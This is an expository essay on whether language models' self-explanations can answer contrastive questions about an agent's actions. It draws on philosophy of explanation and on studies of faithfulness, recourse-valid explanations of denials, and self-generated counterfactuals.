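# Whether language models' self-explanations can answer contrastive questions about their actions

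## What a contrastive question about an action asks

A contrastive question asks why one thing happened rather than some particular other thing. People now ask such questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and behind "agents", which carry out tasks by calling other software. When someone asks an agent why it refunded a customer or deleted a file, it will write a fluent account of its reasons, which researchers call a self-explanation. This account answers a contrastive question only if the reason it gives contributed to the action and bears on the choice between that action and the alternative the questioner has in mind. A reason can contribute to the action without bearing on that choice.

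A standard example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who is said to have told a reporter that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery stores, but it doesn't explain why he robbed anything rather than holding down a job, because banks have money in them whether a person steals or works for a living.

Sutton seems never to have said the line. Banking Exchange's *The unexpurgated search for Willie Sutton* quotes his 1976 memoir, in which he credits it to a reporter short of copy and says instead that he robbed banks because he enjoyed it, and that the money was just "the chips". That answer suits the other question the same words can ask, which is why he robbed rather than clerked. Enjoyment may well explain that choice, but on its own it hardly explains why he picked banks, since early on he burgled jewellery stores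 too. A review of *Doing Things for Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that philosophers have tended to take the question as being about why he robbed at all, and to ask how he came to want easy money so badly.

### Fact and foil

Philosophers write the general form of a contrastive question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is what didn't. In an example from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Elizabeth opens the door because she is hot. This explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. For the second question, being hot is a shared reason, one that favours the fact and the foil equally. A discriminating reason favours the fact over the foil, so removing it shifts the choice between the two. If the air conditioning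 was broken, for example, that would be a discriminating reason. Whether a reason is shared or discriminating depends on the foil, so nobody can sort a model's reasons into good and bad ones without knowing the question.

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, for an audience of AI researchers. His main claim is that people's why-questions are contrastive even when nobody mentions a foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael, and listeners are good at inferring which from language and tone. Miller reports an objection from Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people ask some why-questions simply to learn how a fact came about, usually out of curiosity, and ask contrastive ones when something unexpected has happened. It seems safe to say that why-questions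 are usually contrastive. The dispute matters little for agents, because somebody who questions an agent's action has often expected a different one, and the agent's list of tools supplies the candidate foils. The model may still answer about the wrong foil, which needs a separate test.

### A refund and its alternatives

Suppose a language model works as a customer-service agent and can respond to a complaint in three ways: refund the customer, escalate to a human, or ask for a receipt. Its instructions let it refund up to $50. An angry customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken, and the agent refunds the money. When a supervisor asks why, the agent writes, "The customer was upset and needed help."

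Even if that is true, it is also a reason to escalate, since human staff exist partly to deal with upset customers, and a reason to ask for a receipt, which is one way of getting help to the right person. The supervisor therefore knows no more about the choice than before. "The amount was under my refund limit" could explain why the agent refunded rather than escalated, because the limit determines which complaints it may settle and which it must pass on. It does much less to explain why the agent refunded rather than asked for a receipt, since a shop may well want receipts for small sums too. For that foil, the supervisor would need something like "the order record already showed the purchase".

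This matters most to people who want to change what the agent does. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton imagines a car owner who has a complete explanation of why the car is emitting black smoke. Many of the causes in it are also causes of the car's normal running, so removing one might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, a supervisor who wants the agent to escalate more cases to a human could train it to ignore upset customers without getting it to escalate any case it would otherwise have refunded.

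### The difference condition

Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, proposed a rule for answering contrastive questions in 1990, called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, an answer must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q, the course of events in which Q failed to happen. His example in *Making a Difference* is the philosopher David Lewis's decision to visit Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford. Lewis wanted to go somewhere he had good friends. That was a cause of his going to Monash, but it doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, since he had good friends in Oxford too. Monash had also invited him, and if Oxford had not, the invitation explains the choice.

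Lewis proposed a looser rule, that an explanation should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lipton objects that this rule accepts too many explanations. Suppose both universities had invited Lewis. The Monash invitation still would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it satisfies the rule, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash. An agent can easily give an answer of this kind. "I had a refund tool" cites something that helped cause the refund and would not have caused an escalation, but the agent also had an escalation tool, so the answer doesn't explain why it chose the refund.

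The difference condition works smoothly when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients of whom only one fell ill. Lipton admits that it is harder to apply when there is only one. If we ask why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, the rise in temperature obviously made the difference, but there is no second history in which to look for the missing "corresponding" event. The same problem arises when we ask why an agent refunded rather than escalated, because there is only one conversation and one action. Lipton tentatively suggests adding a counterfactual, which asks what would have been different beforehand if the foil had happened instead, with everything that fact and foil have in common held fixed.

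He also remarks that people would really like to compare an instance with itself under other conditions, but settle for comparing two similar instances because they cannot run that experiment. With a language model, the experiment is more or less possible. The supervisor can give the agent the same conversation again with a $60 kettle and see what it does. Defining a discriminating reason by what happens when it is removed takes advantage of this.

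Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, did roughly this kind of intervention on a language model used as a classifier. The model read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Earlier work had found that such models tend to use word overlap as a shortcut, answering "follows" if all the content words of the second sentence also occur in the first. The researchers erased the information about overlap from the model's internal representation, as far as their method could find it, and measured how much probability "follows" lost relative to each foil, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. The loss was 0.433 against "neither" and 0.006 against "contradicts". Overlap therefore strongly affected the model's preference for "follows" over "neither", but hardly affected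 its preference for "follows" over "contradicts". The classifier wrote no explanations, so the result doesn't show whether a model could report any of this. It does mean that "because the words overlap" would have been an informative answer when the foil was "neither" and a nearly empty one when it was "contradicts".

### How a language model comes to act

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. An agent's action is also text, a short command such as "refund" with an order number, which another program executes. Each action therefore has a probability in a given conversation. For example, the probabilities might be 70% for refunding, 25% for escalating and 5% for asking for a receipt. If the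 supervisor reruns the same conversation many times, the agent will escalate in about a quarter of the runs.

When a model's action is sampled, a reason can explain why refunding had a probability of 70% and escalating only 25%, but not why this particular draw came up "refund". Operators can remove much of the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but many leave it in. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that identical inputs can give different outputs from one run to the next, that the self-explanations vary too, and that a single run is therefore poor evidence about whether an explanation is accurate. The difficulty is, if anything, worse for contrastive questions, because a discriminating reason changes the probability of refunding relative to that of escalating, and one refund isn't enough to estimate either probability.

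Many agents write out some reasoning before they act. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the action depends on that reasoning. Once the agent has written "this is under my limit, so I can settle it myself", the probability of a refund might rise from 70% to nearly 100%. Some of the randomness has then moved from the action to the reasoning, because another sample might have begun "this customer is furious, a human should take over".

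An explanation written after the refund cannot have caused it. The model also produces the explanation from text that already includes the refund, so it can write a reason that fits the refund, whatever produced the choice. A reason written to fit in this way is a rationalisation. If the agent had sampled "escalate" instead, it might have explained just as fluently that the customer was upset and needed help.

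Reasoning written before an action isn't necessarily honest, because a model can write down one consideration and then act on another that is also in the conversation. Asking for reasons first may also alter the decision, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, in which case the supervisor gets an explanation of a slightly different agent's choice. They are pessimistic about explanations in general, arguing that a model produces them by the same process as its answers, with no access to information about that process, so genuine introspection is unlikely. That conclusion may be premature. In the transformer design that nearly all current language models use, the computation for each new token can draw on intermediate results from earlier tokens, so some trace of what led to the refund could in principle reach an explanation given afterwards, though experiments are needed to find out whether it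 does.

### Having a reason and acting on it

The property the supervisor wants is usually called faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) takes its definition from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg: an explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. It is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can ask people how convincing they find an explanation but have no ground truth for whether it is faithful. The two can differ greatly, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) warns that convincing but wrong explanations lead to unsupported confidence. It also finds that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the type of explanation. Other evidence is more encouraging. For example,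 *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that self-explanations help predict what models will do.

The philosopher Donald Davidson drew the underlying distinction in a 1963 essay about people. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. On Davidson's view, as Speaks (2004) reconstructs it in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude to some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind, and it explains the action only if it caused it. Philosophers dispute whether language models have attitudes or beliefs, but the distinction holds even if they have neither, because it concerns whether the reason caused the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a related distinction between reasons that favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed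 observer and reasons that guide the person who acts.

The kettle cost $40 and the limit was $50, so the agent could justify the refund by citing the limit. But if it would also have refunded a $400 coffee machine, the limit was not why it refunded the kettle. The supervisor can't find this out by comparing the explanation with the policy, because both would read the same whether or not the limit affected the decision.

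Causing the action isn't quite enough either. In a later essay, Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he never chose it. Something similar could happen to the agent. The sentence about the limit contains the word "refund", and that word alone might make a refund more likely, whatever the kettle cost. Deleting the sentence would then make the agent more likely to escalate, and "the amount was under my refund limit" would look like a discriminating reason even though the amount had played no part. Changing the price while keeping the sentence would reveal this.

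Davidson also observed that a reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. Suppose someone flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Wanting light explains why they flipped the switch but not why they alerted the prowler, even though the two are the same action. Similarly, "The customer was upset and needed help" explains the refund under the description "helping the customer". Escalating the case or asking for the receipt would also have fitted that description. The agent may really have acted because the customer was upset, as Davidson requires, but the supervisor still wouldn't know why it refunded the money rather than escalating the case.

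## When a true reason fails to explain the choice

"The customer was upset and needed help" doesn't tell the supervisor why the agent refunded rather than escalated, because it favours both actions equally. A true reason can also fail because several reasons were each enough for the action, or because the options were tied and no reason favoured either. These three failures are easy to confuse because removing the stated reason leaves the agent's preference between the two actions unchanged in each case.

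### Reasons that favour both actions

Suppose the supervisor replays an angry complaint many times, then replays it with only the anger removed. The numbers below are invented.

| | Customer upset | Customer calm |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Escalate | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Ask for a receipt | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Odds of refunding to escalating | 2 | 2 |
| Odds of refunding to asking | 6 | about 0.55 |

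The customer's distress doubles the probability of a refund, so it is clearly a cause of the refund. But it also doubles the probability of escalating, and the agent is twice as likely to refund as to escalate whether or not the customer is upset. Distress therefore doesn't explain why the agent refunded rather than escalated. It does help explain why the agent refunded rather than asked for a receipt, because the odds of refunding over asking rise from about 0.55 to 6 when the customer is upset. This agent doesn't treat distress as a reason to ask for a receipt, even though it looked like one, and the supervisor couldn't have learned that from the explanation.

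The contrastive effect of a reason is the change it makes to the log odds between fact and foil:

contrastive effect = ln(odds of fact to foil with the reason) − ln(odds of fact to foil without it)

The effect of distress on refunding rather than asking is ln 6 − ln(0.30/0.55) = ln 11, or about 2.4. Its effect on refunding rather than escalating is ln 2 − ln 2 = 0. A positive effect means that the reason favours the fact, a negative effect means that it favours the foil, and a shared reason has an effect of zero. Effects add up along a chain of actions, so the effect of distress on escalating rather than asking is 0 + 2.4 = 2.4. Distress therefore explains why the agent acted on the complaint rather than requesting paperwork, but not why it refunded rather than escalated.

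Subtracting one probability from the other gives the wrong answer here. The probability of refunding exceeds that of escalating by 0.30 when the customer is upset and by 0.15 when the customer is calm, so distress seems to favour refunding. But the gap grew only because both actions became more likely as asking for a receipt became less likely.

The definition leaves the supervisor to decide whether "without the distress" means cutting the angry sentences or rewriting them calmly, and the two edits may give different numbers. The log odds are undefined if the agent never takes one of the actions, and estimating small effects takes many runs.

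### Whether the contrast adds anything

Some philosophers doubt that contrastive questions are a special kind of question. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) recounts Temple's argument that "Why P rather than Q?" takes for granted that P happened and Q didn't, and just asks "Why P and not Q?" On this view, it is an ordinary why-question about the combined fact that P happened and Q didn't.

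Lipton replied that the longer fact needs a longer answer, because explaining "P and not Q" requires explaining both P and why Q didn't happen. In Miller's example of a barn that burned down, a full answer to the conjunctive question would mention the oxygen in the air and explain why other barns don't usually burn, but the person asking only wants to know what was different about this one.

Another reply to Temple uses the invented numbers. The agent takes one action per complaint, so "it refunded and did not escalate" and "it refunded and did not ask for a receipt" are both true in exactly the runs in which it refunded. If Temple is right, the supervisor's two questions are the same question, and distress is an equally good answer to both, since it doubles the probability of a refund. But the two questions have different useful answers. A defender of Temple could say that the questions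 have the same literal meaning, and that the listener uses context to decide which part of the explanation to give. That may be right about the grammar, but whoever answers the supervisor would still need to know the foil.

### Removing what fact and foil share

Shared reasons are likely to be common, because people tend to ask about foils that resemble the fact. In another of Miller's examples, a program labels a picture as a crow. The bird's beak, feathers and feet are all reasons for the label, but they don't explain why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie". People are more likely to ask about "magpie" than about "emu".

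When an agent stores its goals and options explicitly, a program can find and delete the shared reasons. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for belief-desire-intention agents, which select plans from a library that programmers wrote in advance. The plans form a tree. At some points the agent must carry out every branch, and at others it takes one branch whose conditions hold.

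In Winikoff's example, the agent wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, which can be the agent's own or a colleague's. A colleague named Ann has decent coffee in her office, if she is in. A shop sells good coffee at a high price. Ann is out, so the agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone simply asks why it fetched its own card, the answer has six factors:

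- it wanted kitchen coffee
- its own card was available
- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it preferred using its own card to using a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the only two reasons left are that its own card was available and that it preferred that card.

The program finds the lowest point in the tree where the routes to the fact and the foil divide, which here is the goal of getting a staff card. It leaves out Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee because they belong to a decision higher up, which both routes share. It also leaves out whatever made the agent's earlier actions possible, on the assumption that a person who asks about this action found nothing odd in the earlier ones. When the question names no foil, the program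 works out the answer for every action that could have replaced the fact, and keeps any factor that appears in at least one of those answers.

The availability of the agent's own card is the weaker of the two surviving factors. Lipton's difference condition would reject it because the colleague's card was also available, but a removal test would accept it because the agent would have borrowed a card if it had none of its own. The contrastive effect has the same weakness as the removal test, since anything that makes the fact possible has a large effect on the odds. "I had a refund tool" would pass easily. To learn why the agent preferred one available action to another, a supervisor has to hold the availability of both fixed.

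Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and found that contrastive explanations stay short, with the median length hardly growing once the full explanation has more than about ten factors. A study with 104 participants gave mixed results. People who read contrastive explanations trusted a pancake-making robot (median 3.5 against 3.0 on a five-point scale) and a search-and-rescue drone (3.67 against 3.17) more than people who read full explanations. But when participants compared the explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suspects that some participants had a different foil in mind. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip.

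These explanations are accurate because the program reads them off the same tree that drives the agent. A language model has no such tree to read, so the supervisor has to find out which reasons are shared by changing the input and seeing how the odds change.

### Several reasons, each of them enough

Some accounts of explanation, including Germund Hesslow's, which Miller also describes, require that the effect would not have happened without the cause. If somebody drops a lit cigarette in the hay and the barn burns, the cigarette passes this test because the barn would not have burned without it. But if two people each drop a cigarette and either one would have been enough to start the fire, neither cigarette passes, even though we know what caused the fire.

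An agent can be in the same position. Suppose a shop's rules tell it to escalate any claim over $50, and also any claim where the customer has no receipt and the shop has no record of the order. A customer with no receipt or order record asks for a $400 refund on a coffee machine. The agent's explanation, "The amount was over my refund limit", is true, favours escalating over refunding, and would have been enough by itself. Yet the agent would also have escalated a $40 claim from the same customer.

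Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, give exact definitions for cases like this. They consider a classifier, a program that turns a list of features into a decision. A sufficient reason is a set of the input's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, with no feature to spare. A contrastive reason is a set of features that could reverse the decision if they changed while everything else stayed the same, again with none to spare. The coffee machine has two sufficient reasons:

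- the amount
- the missing receipt together with the missing record

It also has two contrastive reasons:

- the amount together with the missing receipt
- the amount together with the missing record

The two lists determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues prove that the contrastive reasons are exactly the sets of features that contain at least one feature from every sufficient reason and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The same holds with the two kinds of reason swapped. If a change leaves even one sufficient reason intact, that reason still forces the decision, so a change that reverses the decision has to break all of them. Changing a single feature can therefore reverse the decision only if that feature belongs to every sufficient reason.

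*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives a university admissions example with three contrastive reasons: the failed interview alone, an SAT score below 1450 together with a failed essay, and a medium grade average together with the failed essay. The hitting-set relation gives two sufficient reasons for the decision. One is the failed interview with the failed essay, and the other is the failed interview with the SAT score and the grades. An applicant told only about the essay could write a better one and get the same decision, because the interview, SAT score and grades are enough without the essay.

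Changing the right features isn't always enough either, because they also have to change in the right direction. An applicant rejected with a medium grade average presumably wouldn't be admitted with a lower one. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore distinguishes features that make a different decision possible from changes that guarantee one. Its example is a classifier with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if the first two are both "yes" or if the third is "yes". When only the first is "yes", the output is 0. Changing the third to "yes" guarantees a 1 whatever the other two are. Changing the second to "yes" works only if the first stays "yes", so a person who acts on that advice needs to know that the first must not change.

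For agents with more than two actions, the 2020 paper points out that the hitting-set relation holds for questions about why the decision was P rather than anything else, but not for questions about a particular foil. If the customer had found the receipt and lowered the claim to $40, the agent might have asked for a photograph of the fault instead of refunding. The paper suggests answering the more specific question by starting from any input that produces the foil and restoring the original features one at a time, as long as the decision remains the foil. The features that can't be restored are the answer.

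Language models rarely follow rules this strictly, but the same pattern can appear in their odds. Suppose an agent's odds of escalating rather than refunding are 49 to 1 when a claim is large, undocumented, or both, and 1 to 49 when it is neither. For a claim that is both, removing either reason alone has a contrastive effect of 0, as it would if the reason were shared, but removing both has an effect of about 7.8. The supervisor therefore can't conclude that a reason was shared until she has removed it together with the others that might have been enough on their own.

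### Explanations of denied requests

Rules about benefits produce many such cases, because each disqualifying condition usually bars the applicant by itself. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied how language models explain these denials. In one case, a family applying for US public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit. The explanation is true and cites the correct regulation, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

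In the study, an explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing the request. The cited facts must therefore include at least one from every sufficient reason for the decision, not counting the request itself. The tests used seven rule systems, covering food assistance, public housing, student aid and software permissions. In six of them, at least 95% of denials with several reasons could not be reversed by changing only the facts in a single correct reason. The seventh was a useful check because its reasons all shared a feature, so changing the facts in any one of them was enough.

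Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 denials, under several prompts. In the main condition, a model saw the rules, the request and the decision, and had to explain the denial in two to four sentences. Another language model then listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. One author labelled 200 explanations by hand, and those labels led to the same verdict as the other model's lists 95% of the time.

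Arunkumar V's main question was whether correct explanations are also the ones that help the applicant. Each explanation was scored on whether it gave a reason for which the rule system had actually denied the request. The score was then evaluated with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that helps scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it is useless. For the 11 smallest models, the AUROC was 0.93 on denials with one reason and 0.49 on denials with several. The larger models explained only denials with several reasons, and the AUROC for those across all 20 models was also 0.49. So when a denial had several reasons, an explanation's correctness was essentially no guide to whether it would help the applicant.

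Language models acting as judges made the same mistake when asked whether an explanation's reasons were true. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two ratings, and these ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying the explanations that worked. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna had an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B had 0.92, but a third judge had only 0.67.

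Five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of the denials with several reasons, compared with 23% to 70% for the 11 smallest models. The frontier models cited more facts than most of the small ones, but that explains only part of the gap, because citing the same number of facts at random would have worked in at most 45% of cases. Their average fell to 84% on denials with four or more independent reasons. Reasoning before answering also raised the rates of four open models, from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%.

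Telling three small models to say exactly what would need to change, which is roughly the contrastive question, made hardly any difference to recourse validity. Telling models to name every rule behind the denial raised it by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that started below 90%. The weaker models probably tend to stop after finding one good reason, whatever the question, unless explicitly asked for the rest.

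Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would get the request approved, even a change it never mentions. When the study applied the changes that three small models proposed, only 17% to 21% of their explanations got the request approved, while 25% to 34% counted as recourse-valid.

The models were explaining decisions made by an outside rule system, not their own choices, and in the main condition they had the rules in front of them, so the failures can't be failures of introspection. They show that a model can leave out the part of an explanation that matters even when it has all the information it needs. The frontier models' good results also don't show that they could explain their own actions as well, where there is no rule text to consult. When Gemma-4-31B had to explain the denials without the rule text, its recourse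 validity fell from 97% to 58%.

### Tied options

Sometimes a person has no reason for taking one option rather than another. "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes choosing from picking. People choose when their act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences", as Cass Sunstein quotes the paper in *Picking vs. Choosing*, and pick when there are no such differences. A shopper who wants soup and faces a row of identical cans picks one. Wanting soup explains why the shopper took a can, but not why the shopper took that can rather than another.

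Suppose the agent escalates a complaint to Ana when Ben was equally qualified and available. "This customer needed a human" explains why the complaint went to one of them, but not why it went to Ana. If the agent was equally likely to choose either of them, the right answer to "Why Ana rather than Ben?" is that nothing favoured her. A model could easily answer that Ana is good with angry customers, which may be true but doesn't explain the choice if Ben is just as good with them. Experiments are needed to find out whether models give such answers when the choice was random.

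Ties between options seem to be common, although Leibniz, in a passage that Ullmann-Margalit quotes, thought that nobody could choose between absolutely indifferent things because a choice needs some reason or principle. In a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, *Normal Rationality*, Pettigrew explains that tied options need not be identical, as long as their differences don't matter to the person or the person doesn't know about them. People break ties by adopting a rule, such as always taking the left-hand can, and they can follow this rule without preferring that can to the others.

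If the agent sends 95% of complaints to Ana, it may just be taking the first name on its list of staff. The supervisor can check by swapping Ana's and Ben's names on the list. If Ben now gets 95%, the order of the list made the difference, and "her name came first" is the correct answer to why the agent chose Ana rather than Ben. Winikoff's program could get such a case wrong. Whenever a belief-desire-intention agent takes one of several available options at an ordinary choice point, the program infers that the agent valued the others less. If the agent valued the options equally, the program's explanation would include a preference the agent didn't have.

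A tie can matter, as when two patients have equally strong claims to the last appointment of the day. A rule for breaking ties can also have good reasons behind it. When the evidence for and against a defendant is evenly balanced, courts acquit, because society would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. In the agent's case, the supervisor could therefore accept that nothing about the complaint favoured Ana and still object to always breaking ties by list order, which would leave Ana with nearly all the work.

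Other decisions look like ties but aren't. For example, Ana might speak the customer's language while Ben can approve larger refunds, with neither at least as good as the other overall. Ana's language skill still favours her, and without it the agent would be more likely to choose Ben. That skill can explain why the agent chose Ana without showing that she was the better choice.

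## Asking a model what would have changed its choice

The supervisor can ask the agent what would have made it escalate the complaint, instead of asking why it refunded the kettle. Suppose it answers, "I would have escalated if the kettle had cost $60." This answer names the foil and implies a discriminating reason, the amount. The supervisor can check it by changing the price to $60 and running the agent again. Researchers call such an answer a self-generated counterfactual, a changed input that the model proposes as one that would have changed its choice.

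### How the test works

Madsen and colleagues introduced the test in 2024. In their example, Meta's Llama 2 reads a CV and decides that the candidate isn't a good fit for a senior software job. The researchers then ask it to change the CV, with an edit of five words or fewer, so that it would say yes. It changes the candidate's biology degree to a computer science degree. The researchers paste the edited CV into a new session and ask the original question again. If the model now says yes, the counterfactual passes, and the degree seems to have made the difference.

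The session has to be new because a model that can still see the request for a yes may say yes just to comply. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured this effect in seven models on six datasets. They ran each edited input both on its own and with the earlier conversation in view. In one task, a model solved a school maths problem and then had to rewrite it so that the answer became a different number. Llama 70B gave the intended answer to its rewritten problem 13% of the time when it saw the problem on its own, and 61% of the time with the conversation in view. The correct answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on what came before it, so the extra successes are spurious.

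The earlier conversation doesn't always help, though. On a set of yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and medical treatment, the same model's score fell from 90% to 77% when the conversation stayed in its context. Perhaps the model sometimes sticks to its first answer.

If an agent samples its actions, one new session isn't enough to test an edit. If it already escalates the original complaint in 25% of runs, an irrelevant edit has a one in four chance of seeming to work. Most of the studies below avoid this by having the model always take its most probable token.

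### Valid and minimal edits

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge counterfactuals on two criteria in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. A counterfactual is valid if it flips the model's choice in a new session, and minimal if no smaller change would flip it.

Validity alone is easy to achieve. The agent could say it would have escalated if the customer had demanded $9,000, threatened to sue and accused the staff of fraud. This is probably true, but the supervisor can't tell which of the three changes mattered or how large it had to be. Almost any customer-service agent would escalate such a complaint, so the supervisor also learns nothing specific to this agent.

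Mayne, in a blog post also titled *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gives a medical example. A model rates a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 at high risk of heart disease, and would switch to low risk at 110 or below. If the model says it would have switched at 80, its answer is valid but far less informative than 110. If it gives a figure above 110, a doctor might lower the patient's blood pressure slightly and find that the rating hasn't changed. Minimality is usually desirable when explaining a particular decision, but Mayne adds that it may not be when, for instance, someone only wants a rough idea of which inputs lead to a different answer.

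A valid and minimal counterfactual is close to a contrastive reason in Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues' sense, so it can explain the case of the $400 coffee machine with no receipt. An answer that changed only the amount would fail when the case was rerun, so the agent has to mention the missing receipt too. As with other removal tests, the supervisor has to keep the agent's tools fixed, or "If I had had no refund tool" would pass.

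### Measuring how far the edits overshoot

To know whether an edit is minimal, a researcher has to know where the model's choice flips. Ordinary text has too many possible edits to check, so Mayne and colleagues used small artificial datasets. In one, a model sees a person's age and education and judges whether the person earns more than $50,000. There are 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so the researchers could record the model's answer for all 1,920 combinations. This gave them the model's complete decision boundary, the line between the inputs that get one answer and those that get the other. The other two datasets covered house prices (1,600 combinations of floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors) and heart disease (1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol). The models' judgments didn't need to be accurate, because the test compares each model only with itself.

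They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which takes the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's full range and averages these fractions over all the features. Adding a bedroom to a house is a change of a quarter of the range from 1 to 5, so averaged over four features the distance is 0.25/4, or about 0.06. Adding 500 square feet gives a distance of only about 0.01. The overshoot of a valid edit is its distance from the original input minus the distance of the nearest input that would have flipped the choice.

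Seven models took the test, including GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic. Each was asked for a counterfactual with no limit on its size and, separately, for the smallest one that would work. These are the averages across the seven, with overshoot counted for valid edits only:

| | Valid, any size | Valid, smallest requested | Overshoot, any size | Overshoot, smallest requested |
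|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

When the models could make changes of any size, they nearly always flipped their own choice, but the changes were often very large. When o3 had to turn a house into one that it would price above $1.5 million, it returned the biggest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Only 2.89% of the models' answers made the smallest change that would flip the choice.

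Asking for the smallest edit raised that figure to 14.9%, but most of the edits no longer flipped the choice. On the income data, validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The small overshoots in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a tiny edit can only flip a choice that was already close to the boundary. No model found the exact minimal counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

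How bad this is for contrastive explanation depends on how the edits failed. If the agent says it would have escalated at $45 but actually switches at $50, it has the number wrong but the reason right. If it says it would have escalated for a calmer customer, it has the reason wrong too. Validity counts both answers as failures, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show how far the failed edits fell short. Measuring the odds between fact and foil would separate the two cases. An edit that lowers the odds of refunding from 49:1 to 2:1 doesn't change the most probable choice, but it does show that the reason matters a great deal.

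### Why small edits fail

Movement of the model's decision boundary seems to explain few of the failed edits. If rewording the question changes a model's answers, an edit might fail under one wording and succeed under another. Mayne and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B judge the income data under 50 wordings, with random sampling switched on. Its answers changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had failed originally failed under all 50 wordings.

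Another possible explanation is that models can't work out which edit is smallest. The researchers showed each model a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was nearest by Gower's distance. Guessing would give 25%. The four models without built-in reasoning scored between 58% and 72%, so poor arithmetic may have held them back. The three reasoning models scored at least 98%, and o3 got every question right, yet o3's smallest edits were valid only 40% of the time on the same house data. With Llama 3.3 70B, the trade-off between validity and minimality also persisted under three other distance measures and 20 rewordings of the request.

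A better explanation is that the models weren't predicting their own behavior. The researchers read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while working on the house data. The samples contained no explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer about the edited house. They relied on general observations, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often referred to the boundary as if it belonged to some other model that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't inspect. Such reasoning is enough to find an edit that flips the choice, but not to locate the boundary.

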